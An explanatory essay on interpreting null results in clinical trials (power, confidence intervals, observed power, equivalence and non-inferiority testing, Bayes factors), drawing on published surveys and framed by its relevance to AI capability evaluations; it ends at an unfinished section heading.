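# How clinical trials report null results, and what AI capability evaluation can take from them

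## Why is failing to find an effect not the same as showing there is none?

Before a company releases a large AI model, its own staff and sometimes outside testers run tests, usually called capability evaluations, to see whether the model can do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. Many of these tests find nothing, in one of two ways. Testers may let the model try a task several times and see it fail every time. Or they may give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources such as web search, and find that the people with the model do no better.

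A null result means only that the effect or capability people looked for did not turn up, whatever the reason. If a model fails a task ten times, it may be incapable of the task, or it may succeed about once in fifty attempts. If a study finds no benefit from a model's help, the help may be worthless, or the groups may have been too small to distinguish even a large benefit from ordinary differences between people.

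Medical statisticians have written about the same problem in clinical trials since at least the 1970s. Their argument relies on a few technical terms.

### The terms

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2012) describes a hypothetical trial in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*. Doctors randomly assign 1,000 patients to a new treatment and another 1,000 to a placebo. In the treatment group 48 patients suffer an adverse event, compared with 32 in the placebo group. The relative risk is 48 divided by 32, or 1.5. The treatment may have caused the extra events, or the treated group may have had bad luck.

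In a hypothesis test, researchers assume a definite answer, usually that the treatment makes no difference (the null hypothesis), and measure how badly the data fit that assumption. The p-value is the probability of getting data that fit at least as badly if that assumption, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were correct. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less and "non-significant" when it is more, so the result of Greenland's trial, with a p-value of 0.07, is non-significant. The cut-off also sets the false-positive rate. If a treatment does nothing, about one trial in twenty will still give a significant result.

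Nothing obliges anyone to test only the supposition of no difference. One can run the same test on a relative risk of 1.2, or 2, or 3, and keep every value for which p stays above 0.05. The values that survive make up the 95% confidence interval, and here they run from 0.97 to 2.33. So these data are compatible with a treatment that is very slightly protective and also with one that more than doubles the risk. (The "95%" describes the method. In a long run of sound studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, which does not give any single interval a 95% chance of containing it.)

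Power, which is used in planning a study, is the probability that the study will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. A claim of "high power" is therefore incomplete without that size. Greenland's trial has more than 85% power to detect a doubling of the risk, but considerably less to detect a 25% increase. Power increases with the number of patients and the frequency of events.

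*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these quantities, several of which concern null results. A p-value of 0.40 does not mean the null hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true, since the calculation assumes it is true. Nor is a p-value of 0.70 evidence for "no effect". The hypothesis that fits the data best, with a p-value of 1, is that the true effect equals the observed one, and many others fit nearly as well. A non-significant result also does not indicate the size of the effect, because noise in a small study can hide a large one.

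### Altman and Bland's argument

In the best-known statement of the problem, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" when it has found no significant difference. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

The first trial compared a drug, octreotide, with sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects swollen veins to close them. The patients had variceal bleeding, which comes from such veins, usually in the gullet. The trialists reported calculating that they would need 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that number, they had a 5% chance of a significant result if the true difference was the one they considered clinically worthwhile. The result was not significant, and they concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although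 the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

That 5% chance of a significant result equals the test's false-positive rate. The test would have come out non-significant about 19 times in 20 whether the treatments differed by the worthwhile amount or not at all. A non-significant result was therefore likely before anyone enrolled, and it gave almost no evidence about which of the two was true.

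The octreotide case is an example of overclaiming, but it doesn't settle whether the two treatments differ. Altman and Bland's other example is more informative because researchers eventually found the answer. It concerns 24 randomised trials of fibrinolytic drugs (mostly streptokinase), which dissolve clots, in patients who had just had a heart attack. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut mortality by 22%, a highly significant result, even though only five of the trials had reached significance on their own. A reader who counted the other 19 as evidence against the treatment would have wrongly rejected it. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of streptokinase.

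Pooling non-significant studies can reveal an effect because random errors tend to cancel as patients accumulate, while a real effect does not. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies each have a p-value of 0.10, so none is significant, but a standard formula for combining the p-values gives 0.01. A set of studies can therefore contain good evidence of an effect even when no single study finds a significant one.

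Altman and Bland cited a classic survey to show how common cases like those two were. Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978), in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, re-examined 71 "negative" randomised trials and calculated what size of effect each could have detected. Sixty-seven of the trials had a more than 10% risk of missing a true 25% improvement, and 50 had that much risk of missing even a 50% improvement. Freiman and colleagues wrote that many of the therapies recorded as no different from control had "not received a fair test".

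(Altman and Bland describe the sample as trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 1978–9, which cannot be right for a survey that the journal printed in September 1978. Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994), in *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, give the years as 1960 to 1977 and the number of journals as 20.)

Freiman and colleagues also calculated 90% confidence intervals, which gave slightly more favorable counts. A 25% improvement remained possible in 57 of the 71 trials, and a 50% improvement in 34. So at least ten trials that were too small to reliably detect a 25% improvement still ruled one out, because their results happened to fall far enough in the other direction. Power describes how likely a study was to detect an effect of a given size, whereas the interval shows which effect sizes remain plausible given its data. This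 difference matters when power is calculated after a trial.

The survey had been cited more than 700 times by 1994 but seems to have changed little. Moher and colleagues read all 383 randomised trials that *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal* published in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990, and classed 102 as negative. Of the 70 with a simple enough design, 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% relative difference and 36% had at least 80% power to detect a 50% difference, with no consistent improvement over the years. Only 20 of the 102 reports commented on whether the observed difference would matter clinically. Moher and colleagues add that 25% and 50% may be very large differences for real treatments. Fibrinolytic drugs, for example, cut deaths from heart attacks by 22%, which is less than the smaller of the two.

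Altman and Bland extended the point from treatments to harms. A doctor can reasonably decline a new drug until there is positive evidence for it, but waiting for positive evidence that something is harmful leaves people exposed to it in the meantime. Their examples included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy from cows, where the public kept hearing that there was "no evidence" of a link. They advised asking whether there are any data at all and, if there are, asking for an estimate of the size of the association with its interval. A capability evaluation is also a search for harm, and it is easy to mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

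### How often researchers still make the mistake

Nine years later, a *BMJ* editorial with the same title, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Alderson, 2004), asked authors to report uncertain results and to be clear about the uncertainty. Its example was a randomised trial of two programmes for reducing HIV transmission. Alderson reported that, compared with the control group, one programme had a rate ratio for new infections of 0.94 (interval 0.60 to 1.45) and the other had a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.63 to 1.58). The second estimate is exactly "no difference", but the data are still compatible with an infection rate more than a third lower than the control group's or more than half higher.

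Within two months, a letter by Altman and Bland (2004), *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, agreed with Alderson and pointed out that papers in the same issue of the journal had ignored the advice. One reported a trial of adenoidectomy, the surgical removal of the adenoids, to prevent further middle-ear infections. The trialists concluded that the operation is not effective and that they could not recommend it, but their confidence interval was compatible with an absolute reduction in risk of 18%.

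This case is less clear-cut than the octreotide trial. The trialists were looking for a 25% reduction, and if that figure is on the same absolute scale, their data did count against an effect of that size. But the data did not exclude a somewhat smaller one. Whether 18 points would be worth an operation depends on patients' priorities, which no statistical test can settle, and the phrase "not effective" leaves that question out.

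Surveys suggest that researchers outside medicine also often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 or 2021. Each article mentioned one of its own non-significant findings in its discussion section. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles presented the finding as an absence of effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. They had expected the error to become rarer after years of statistical education. They reported the differences between the years as non-significant.

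Their figure comes from strict coding rules. Where an article discussed its null finding more than once, the coders picked the passage that seemed to reveal most about what the article's authors believed, and they counted soft phrases such as "the groups were similar" as misreadings. Earlier surveys, which covered different journals and mostly used more lenient rules, found 38%, 63% and 72%. None of the articles Murphy and colleagues examined specified the smallest effect that its authors would have considered of interest. Murphy and colleagues use this to answer the obvious defence that "no effect" is ordinary shorthand for "no effect worth bothering about". If the psychologists did mean that, their articles did not say how small an effect had to be to qualify.

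In economics, Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected null claims from the abstracts of 158 articles in the five most prestigious journals, published between 2020 and 2023. There were 279 such claims, and 203 of them, just over 72%, stated flatly that a relationship was absent or negligible, with no mention of statistical significance, of magnitude or of a lack of evidence. (Fitzgerald's introduction gives the 72% as a share of abstracts, but the count behind it is of claims.)

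A flat claim of no effect may be true, and economists often have large datasets. Fitzgerald could rework 876 of the estimates behind these claims, and most had at least 80% power to detect a modest effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. But 32% had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that size. He also put the estimates through equivalence tests, which are used to check whether an effect is too small to matter and are the subject of the next section. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed, depending on how he ran the tests. Economists seem aware of the problem. The median researcher among 62 whom Fitzgerald surveyed would tolerate a failure rate of 11% to 13% but predicted one of 35% to 38%.

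### What a null result is worth

Failing to find an effect is some evidence that there is none, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the study was to find the effect if it existed. Someone who searches a small flat for an hour and finds no dog has some evidence that there isn't one. Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is therefore false if taken literally, though it is a good corrective to treating a null result as proof of no effect.

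Power is what allows us to put a number on this. Suppose all a reader knows about a study is that its result was non-significant at the usual cut-off. If there is no effect, the probability of that outcome is 95%, since the false-positive rate is 5%. If there is an effect of the size for which the study had 90% power, the probability is 10%. The outcome is therefore 95/10, or 9.5, times as probable under "no effect" as under "an effect of that size". A ratio of this kind is called a likelihood ratio. In general,

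$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{non-significant} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{non-significant} \mid \text{effect of the stated size})} = \frac{0.95}{1 - \text{power}}$$

| Power for the stated effect | Chance of missing it | Ratio in favour of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1 to 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 |
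| 99% | 1% | 95 to 1 |

The octreotide trial belongs in the top row, so its null result has almost no value as evidence. A null result is very weak evidence against an effect at 20% power but respectable evidence at 90%, and dismissing the latter as "absence of evidence" is also a mistake.

Turning the ratio into a probability that the effect is absent requires knowing how plausible the effect was beforehand. Suppose earlier work makes it nine times as likely that a drug has the stated effect as that it has none. A null result at 90% power lowers those odds to roughly even, while one at 20% power lowers them only to about 7.6 to 1. The chance of being wrong when one concludes "no effect" therefore depends on the prior odds as well as the power. Greenland and colleagues also list as a misreading the belief that 90% power makes this chance 10%.

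Each ratio also holds for one effect size only. Take a study with 90% power for some effect and ask about an effect half as large. With the usual normal approximation the power drops to about 37%, and the ratio to 1.5 to 1. The same null result from the same study is decent evidence against the large effect and almost none against the smaller one. Anyone who reports "no effect" on the strength of high power has to say which effect they mean. (For a model that fails every attempt at a task, the chance of at least one success takes the place of power, and it depends in the same way on which success rate one has in mind.)

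The ratio of 9.5 to 1 is an average over all non-significant results, from two groups with identical outcomes to a p-value of 0.051. It is the right figure for a reader who knows only that the result was non-significant. A reader who has the data should use them, because they can favour the opposite conclusion. Greenland invented his trial to show this. Its power to detect a doubled risk was over 85%, so the verdict "non-significant" alone would favour "no effect" over a doubling by more than 6 to 1. But the counts of 48 and 32 favour the doubling by about 2.3 to 1. The observed relative risk of 1.5 is proportionally closer to 2 than to 1, and the p-value for a doubling is 0.20, nearly three times the p-value for no effect. A trial with 32 events in each group would also be non-significant with high power, but by the same formula it would have favoured "no effect" by about 50 to 1.

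### Power calculated from the result

A null result's value depends on the study's power, but the most common way of calculating power after a study ends is worthless. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) explains why.

The procedure is to assume that the observed effect is the true effect, then calculate how likely a study of the same design would be to detect it. Statistical software reports this probability as "observed power". Those who use it reason that if observed power is high and the result is non-significant, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect and found none, so the null hypothesis is probably right or close to it.

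But the observed effect and its standard error also determine the p-value. For any given test the observed power is just the p-value on another scale. In the simplest case, a one-sided test of a mean whose standard error is known, with z standing for the points of the normal curve that correspond to the cut-off α and to the p-value,

$$\text{observed power} = 1 - \Phi(z_\alpha - z_p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a cut-off of 0.05, a p-value of 0.05 always comes with an observed power of 50%. A p-value of 0.08 comes with about 40%, one of 0.20 with about 21%, and one of 0.50 with 5%. The number of patients and the scatter in the data make no separate contribution, because the p-value has absorbed them already. Nor can the hoped-for combination of a non-significant result and a high observed power occur in a test of this kind, since anything non-significant comes out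 below 50%. (Hoenig and Heisey note exceptions for some unusual test statistics.)

Interpreting null results by their observed power also ranks the evidence in the wrong order. Suppose two studies are non-significant, one with a p-value of 0.08 and the other with 0.50. The first has higher observed power, so this reasoning treats it as better evidence for "no effect", even though its data fit "no effect" worse. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. Greenland adds that the practice counts the data twice. A sentence such as "no significant difference (p = 0.10) despite high power" seems to report two facts, but if the power is observed power, it only restates the p-value.

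This misuse was common. Hoenig and Heisey list 19 journals with articles that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and two of those journals had a policy of asking authors for them. Hoenig and Heisey have some sympathy with the motive. In fields such as environmental protection and product safety, people want to avoid missing a real harm. They turned to power calculations because they traditionally tested the hypothesis of "no impact", which was the wrong hypothesis to start from. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey*, a 2016 post on the Replicability-Index blog, accepts that observed power is often uninformative about a single test, but complains that people cite Hoenig and Heisey's paper as though it condemned every power calculation based on observed effects.

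Researchers can also calculate power for an effect size chosen independently of the trial's result, such as the smallest benefit that patients would notice or the level of harm at which a regulator would act. This power is therefore not a restatement of the p-value, and it is the kind that the ratios in the table above require. Moher and colleagues wanted researchers to report it for every trial, and to calculate it afterwards if nobody had done so beforehand.

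Hoenig and Heisey reject even the use of power to interpret results that are already in. In their example, the estimate is 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is just non-significant and a true effect of 4 is still compatible with the data. Yet the power to detect an effect of 4 is about 97%, so someone reasoning from power would say that such an effect is all but excluded. The same problem arises in Greenland's trial. A 2016 reply on the Error Statistics blog, with the same title as Greenland's paper, *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, defends ordinary power analysis and attributes such problems to its misuse, but does not claim that Greenland made an error.

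Everyone in this dispute accepts the arithmetic and agrees that power is the right thing to consider when planning a study. Power is also the best guide available to a reader who is given only a study's verdict and no data. But once there is an estimate with a confidence interval, readers can use the interval to answer the question they wanted to answer with power, and the interval is harder to manipulate.

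Greenland encountered the manipulation as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in litigation over gabapentin, an anti-epileptic drug, and suicidal behaviour. The defence's statistician stated that the pooled trials, with 4,932 patients, had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18. Nobody had claimed that figure, and by Greenland's account the statistician had worked backwards to it from the 80%. The statistician had also assumed a background rate of 0.22%, taken from placebo patients in trials of all anti-epileptics, when the rate among placebo patients in the gabapentin trials was 0.05%. The power to detect a doubling of the risk, the figure courts often use, was under 25% with the defence's background rate and under 10% with the observed one. Greenland's reply hardly depends on trusting him, because the gabapentin trials contained three events in total and the 95% confidence interval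 for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41.

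## How can a study show that an effect is too small to matter?

*Making 'null effects' informative*, a review of methods for handling null results, points out that no study can show that an effect is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. But researchers can show that an effect is smaller than a size they specify. They usually do this with an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the effect is at least that large, rather than that it is zero.

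An ordinary test assumes that two treatments do not differ. A small or noisy study seldom overturns that assumption, so a poor study helps anyone who wants to claim that the treatments are alike. An equivalence test assumes that the treatments differ by enough to matter. Researchers can claim equivalence only if the data fit that assumption badly, so a poor study leaves them unable to make the claim.

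"Enough to matter" needs a number, the margin, which researchers fix before they see the data. If δ is the true difference and Δ the margin, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\delta| \ge \Delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\delta| < \Delta$$

The null hypothesis is now that the difference is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. Rejecting it supports the conclusion that any difference is too small to matter.

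### The two one-sided tests procedure

The standard equivalence test comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, splits the null hypothesis in two because a difference can be too large in either direction.

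Let D be the observed difference (new treatment minus old) and SE its standard error. The procedure has three steps.

1. The lower test assumes that the new treatment falls short by Δ or more. Researchers calculate how many standard errors D lies above −Δ.
2. The upper test assumes that the new treatment exceeds the old one by Δ or more. Researchers calculate how many standard errors D lies below +Δ.
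3. They declare equivalence only if both distances reach the critical value:

$$\frac{D + \Delta}{SE} \ge t_{1-\alpha,\nu} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta - D}{SE} \ge t_{1-\alpha,\nu}$$

Here α is the error rate allowed for each test, usually 5%. The critical value is the point that cuts off the top 5% of Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and in large samples the critical value is about 1.645.

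The two conditions hold exactly when D − 1.645 SE is no lower than −Δ and D + 1.645 SE is no higher than +Δ. These are the ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval, so researchers can skip the tests, calculate the interval, and declare equivalence if all of it lies within the margins.

The 90% interval comes from allowing each test a 5% error in one tail, so it is not a relaxed standard. Running two tests also does not double the risk of a false claim. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the true difference cannot be below −Δ and above +Δ at once, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and researchers have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Using a 95% interval would lower the procedure's error rate to 2.5%.

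### The same percentages in two trials

Suppose a new treatment succeeds in 60% of patients and the old one in 62%, and the investigators had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 percentage points either way would not matter. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with n patients in each arm, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 50 patients per arm, the standard error is 9.75 points. The observed difference of −2 is 8 points (0.82 standard errors) above the lower margin and 12 points (1.23 standard errors) below the upper margin. Both distances are less than the required 1.645 standard errors. The 90% interval runs from about −18 to +14 points, so the new treatment could be much worse or much better than the old one, and the trial is inconclusive.

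With 300 patients per arm, the standard error falls to 3.98 points. The same 8 and 12 points are now 2.01 and 3.01 standard errors. The 90% interval runs from about −8.5 to +4.5, entirely inside the margins, so the investigators can declare the treatments equivalent.

Both trials' results are non-significant in the ordinary test of "no difference", with p-values of 0.84 and 0.62. A reader could not tell from the p-values alone which trial had ruled out a difference of 10 points. A reader who took a higher p-value as better evidence for "no difference" would pick the wrong trial.

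The smaller trial could not have shown equivalence at these success rates. Its interval extends 16 points on either side of the estimate, so it would have gone past the margins even if the two arms had identical results. The interval could fit within the margins with about 130 patients per arm, but only if both arms had almost the same success rate.

### Schuirmann's case against relying on power

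When Schuirmann wrote, bioequivalence studies had a standard method, which he called the power approach. Researchers ran the ordinary test, and if the result was non-significant, they estimated the power to detect a difference as large as the margin. If that power was at least 80%, they declared the products equivalent. This calculation is sounder than "observed power", but Schuirmann showed that a test based on it is still a bad one.

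In his example the margin is 20 units and the study is small, with 10 degrees of freedom. Suppose the observed difference is 10 units. If the standard error is 6, the difference is non-significant and the estimated power is above 80%, so the result counts as equivalence under the power approach. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant, so the result no longer counts as equivalence, even though the estimate is more precise. Two one-sided tests correctly reverse these conclusions, because the 90% interval extends to almost 21 units in the imprecise study, which is past the margin, but only to about 14 in the precise one.

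The power approach also has an unpredictable error rate. Some users believed the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence was 5%, because they ran the ordinary test at that level, and others believed it was 20%, the complement of 80% power. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum is 6.0% with 10 degrees of freedom and 9.6% with 40, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. In very precise studies the error rate falls almost to zero, but so does the chance of recognising products that really are equivalent, because even a trivial difference becomes significant.

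### Non-inferiority

Often only one direction matters. If a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take than the old one, doctors may want to know only that it is not much less effective, and nobody will object if it turns out better. Researchers then run a non-inferiority test, which is the lower test on its own. They declare the new treatment non-inferior if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −Δ, and they ignore the upper end. (At a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, a common choice, they use the 95% interval.)

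In the example above, the trial with 300 patients per arm also shows non-inferiority, since its interval goes no lower than −8.5, while the trial with 50 does not. A trial can also show non-inferiority without showing equivalence. If the new treatment had succeeded in 66% of 300 patients and the old one in 60% of another 300, the interval would run from about −0.5 to +12.5 points. The new treatment would be non-inferior, but the investigators could not call the two equivalent, because the new one might be better by more than the margin.

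When the outcome is a harm, the margin is an upper limit on the increase. Researchers who want to show that a drug does not raise the rate of heart attacks by as much as a stated amount need only the upper test. Evaluators would need the same test to show that access to an AI model does not make novices much better at a dangerous task.

Even when a study passes either kind of test, its conclusion also depends on assay sensitivity, the study's ability to detect a difference if one exists. Two treatments can look alike because both work or because neither does, and careless measurement can hide a real difference.

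### Four possible outcomes

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so there are four combinations of answers. The table keeps the margins at plus or minus 10 points.

| Success rates, new and old | Patients per arm | p-value, ordinary test | 90% interval, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 62% | 50 | 0.84 | −18.0 to +14.0 | Inconclusive |
| 60% and 62% | 300 | 0.62 | −8.5 to +4.5 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
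| 60% and 62% | 6,000 | 0.025 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Significant but negligible |
| 50% and 62% | 300 | 0.003 | −18.6 to −5.4 | Significant, not equivalent |

An effect can be statistically significant and still negligible, because "significant" here does not mean "important". With 6,000 patients per arm, the investigators can be fairly confident that the new treatment is slightly worse, and very confident that the gap is far smaller than 10 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer that gave psychologists a spreadsheet and software for the procedure, sets the margin at the "smallest effect size of interest", the smallest effect that researchers would consider worthwhile. By that standard, an effect below the margin is not worth pursuing, however small its p-value.

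Some researchers run an equivalence test only if the ordinary test comes out non-significant, a routine known as conditional equivalence testing. They therefore miss cases where an effect is statistically significant but too small to matter. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics*, objects that researchers who follow this routine would never set an equivalence margin in very large datasets, where almost everything is significant.

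An inconclusive equivalence test does not show a difference, just as a non-significant result does not show equivalence. Schuirmann notes that further studies of the same products might still show equivalence. For example, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of experiments on how jurors reach judgments, tested whether the authority of a source made a difference, with margins of 0.2 standard deviations either way. In one experiment, the estimate was 0.015 and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.003, which supports equivalence. In another, the estimate was −0.102 and the p-value was 0.051, which the reanalysis reports as inconclusive.

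Both verdicts depend on the margin. The experiment that passed at 0.2 would also have passed at 0.15 but not at 0.1, and the one that failed would have passed at 0.25. A finding of equivalence therefore means little unless the margin is reported with it, and someone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can reach almost any verdict.

### How many people it takes

For a non-inferiority test on success rates, if both treatments truly succeed at the same rate p, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately

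$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where α is the one-sided error rate, 1 − β is the power, and each z is the corresponding point of the normal curve. Power here means the probability of successfully showing non-inferiority. With a success rate of 60%, a 5% error rate and 90% power, the z values are 1.645 and 1.282. A margin of 10 points then requires about 412 patients per arm, and a margin of 5 points about 1,645.

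Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the formula squares the margin. With a margin of 1 point, a trial would need more than 41,000 patients per arm. This gives researchers a motive to choose a wide margin.

The formula also assumes that the two treatments have the same true success rate. If the true rate is 60% for the new treatment and 62% for the old one, the difference is only 8 points short of the 10-point margin, and the trial needs about 637 patients per arm instead of 412.

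Showing equivalence takes more patients than showing non-inferiority, because the confidence interval has to stay within the margin on both sides. The usual approximation replaces β with β/2 in the formula, which raises the required sample size to about 520 patients per arm for a 10-point margin and about 2,078 for a 5-point margin. By the same approximation, the trial with 300 patients per arm in the worked example had about a 61% chance of showing equivalence even if the treatments were identical.

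### The objection that these tests have too little power

Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to See Here?*, accept the logic of equivalence testing but doubt that it is always practical. They came to it through difference-in-differences studies, which policy researchers use to compare how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers therefore often test whether the trends differed before the policy, find p above 0.05, and declare them parallel. A later version of the paper reports that 18 of the 51 difference-in-differences studies published in *JAMA* and *JAMA Internal Medicine* between 2018 and 2022 tested for a difference in linear trends in roughly this way.

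A non-inferiority test would rightly require researchers to show that any distortion is small. But Bilinski and Hatfield show that, under simple assumptions, the power to rule out an effect of a given size when there is none equals the power to detect an effect of that size when it is real. A study designed to detect a policy effect of 10 points can therefore just about rule out a 10-point distortion from unequal trends. It usually can't rule out a 5-point distortion, which could still account for half the finding. Under the same assumptions, a study with 75% power to detect the full effect has about 31% power to rule out a distortion half as large. Some checks also produce statistics in units that researchers can't relate to the research question, which makes it hard to set a margin.

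In 2018 they advised using non-inferiority tests where feasible and considering alternatives elsewhere. Researchers can sometimes choose a method that does not need the assumption. Another option is to run the non-inferiority test with a looser cut-off, such as 0.25. A researcher who relies on a non-significant result from a test with 75% power already accepts a 25% chance of missing the problem, and the looser cut-off makes that risk explicit. Researchers can also do a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the main result would change if the assumption were wrong by a plausible amount.

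The later version is more optimistic. In it, Bilinski and Hatfield fit one model that assumes parallel trends and another that allows the trends to differ. They then test whether the two estimates of the policy's effect differ by less than a margin, which is therefore on a scale that people care about. They find that the test has high power when the trends are parallel and the margin matches an effect that the study could reliably detect.

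The 2018 objection still applies to anyone who needs to exclude a smaller effect. It gives reason to expect many inconclusive results, but that hardly justifies returning to the ordinary test. A study that cannot rule out a 5-point distortion has the same limitation under either test, but with the ordinary test its authors are likely to report that they found no problem.

### Bayesian alternatives

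Some statisticians prefer to compare hypotheses directly with a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio in which the rival hypothesis can cover a range of possible effects, each weighted by how plausible it was before the study. Researchers have to choose these weights, called the prior.

A Bayes factor can compare the hypothesis of exactly no difference with the hypothesis of some difference, where the second has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. For the trial with 50 patients per arm, the Bayes factor favours no difference by about 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence. For the trial with 300 per arm, it is about 2.4 to 1. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the ratios rise to 2.2 and 4.5 to 1, because the wider prior puts more probability on large differences, which did not occur.

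A Bayes factor can measure how strongly the data support the null hypothesis, which an ordinary p-value cannot, but the result depends on the prior. It may also answer a different question, because evidence that an effect is exactly zero and evidence that it is negligible support different claims, as Patra and Jha (2026) stress in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a critical review of a decade of statistical reform. In the trial with 6,000 patients per arm, the Bayes factor with the 10-point prior is close to 1 to 1, so the data barely distinguish no effect from some effect, yet they decisively rule out a 10-point difference. Researchers can also define the hypotheses by a margin instead of by zero, and *baymedr* (2019), a software package for medical trials, calculates Bayes factors for equivalence and non-inferiority designs.

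A different Bayesian method uses the same margins without the tests. Researchers define a region of practical equivalence, here plus or minus 10 points, and calculate the probability that the true difference lies inside it. If they start with a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, the probability is about 68% for the trial with 50 patients per arm and about 98% for the trial with 300. Most readers want this kind of statement, and a confidence interval does not give it. With a flat prior, however, the method adds little to the tests, because the remaining 2% or so in the larger trial is the sum of the p-values from the lower and upper tests. The method adds more when researchers have real prior information to include, but a reader who rejects the prior has no reason to accept the probability.

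### Three-sided tests and plain intervals

Fitzgerald prefers three-sided testing, which he takes from a 2010 paper by Goeman, Solari and Stijnen. It addresses cases like the last row of the table of outcomes, where the success rates are 50% and 62%. There, the ordinary test shows that the new treatment is worse and the equivalence test fails, but neither test establishes that the difference exceeds 10 points.

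In three-sided testing, researchers divide all possible differences into three regions: worse by more than the margin, within the margins, and better by more than the margin. They then test whether the true difference lies in one of these regions. The test for the middle region is the usual pair of one-sided tests at 5%. The outer two tests run at 2.5% each, because either could wrongly find a meaningful difference when the treatments are equivalent. In practice, researchers look for a 90% confidence interval entirely inside the margins or a 95% confidence interval entirely beyond one of them.

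With success rates of 50% and 62% and 300 patients per arm, the 95% interval runs from about −20 to −4 points. It crosses the margin, so the result is inconclusive despite the p-value of 0.003. If the new treatment had succeeded in only 42% of patients, the interval would run from about −28 to −12, and researchers could conclude that it is worse by an amount that matters. The conclusion depends on the margin, so Fitzgerald suggests also reporting the ordinary test where the margin might change over time. For example, a gain that an organisation would ignore when healthy might matter a great deal to it in financial distress.

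The simplest alternative is to report the estimate with its confidence interval and give no verdict on equivalence. Readers can then compare the interval with whatever margin they consider right. Someone who thinks a 5-point loss is serious can see that an interval from −8.5 to +4.5 does not rule one out, which they could not have seen from the word "equivalent" alone. But without a margin, authors can describe almost any result as reassuring, and a regulator who has to approve or refuse a drug needs a rule with a known error rate.

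These options are easy to combine. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies the procedure to repeated training runs of a model and recommends printing the 90% interval next to the margin. Readers can then see the decision, how much it depends on the choice of margin, and the direction of any remaining difference.

### Current advice

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner argue in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (*PNAS*, August 2026) that biologists still use equivalence tests too little. One of their examples compares heart rates in two small groups. The p-value is 0.28, and they can easily imagine an article reporting that heart rate "did not differ". But an equivalence test with margins of 3 beats per minute either way is inconclusive. A second comparison, with many more measurements and the same margins, does show equivalence.

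They recommend stating the margins prominently, justifying them, and always reporting the size of the effect, ideally with a measure of its uncertainty. A strict yes-or-no cut-off is useful in regulatory or pre-registered work, but in exploratory research they are content for readers to treat the two p-values as a matter of degree or to compare the 90% interval with the margins directly. They also provide a free online calculator for researchers who do not write code.

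Another of their examples shows that ruling out an effect can be useful even when no patient's treatment depends on it. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and a researcher suspects that the muscle has become acidic. Earlier work suggests that weakening the muscle that much would take a drop of about 0.3 pH units. The researcher sets the margins at 0.1 units either way and measures the pH. If the test shows equivalence, acidity alone cannot explain the weakness, and the researcher has to look for another cause.

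## Who decides how small is small enough, and when?

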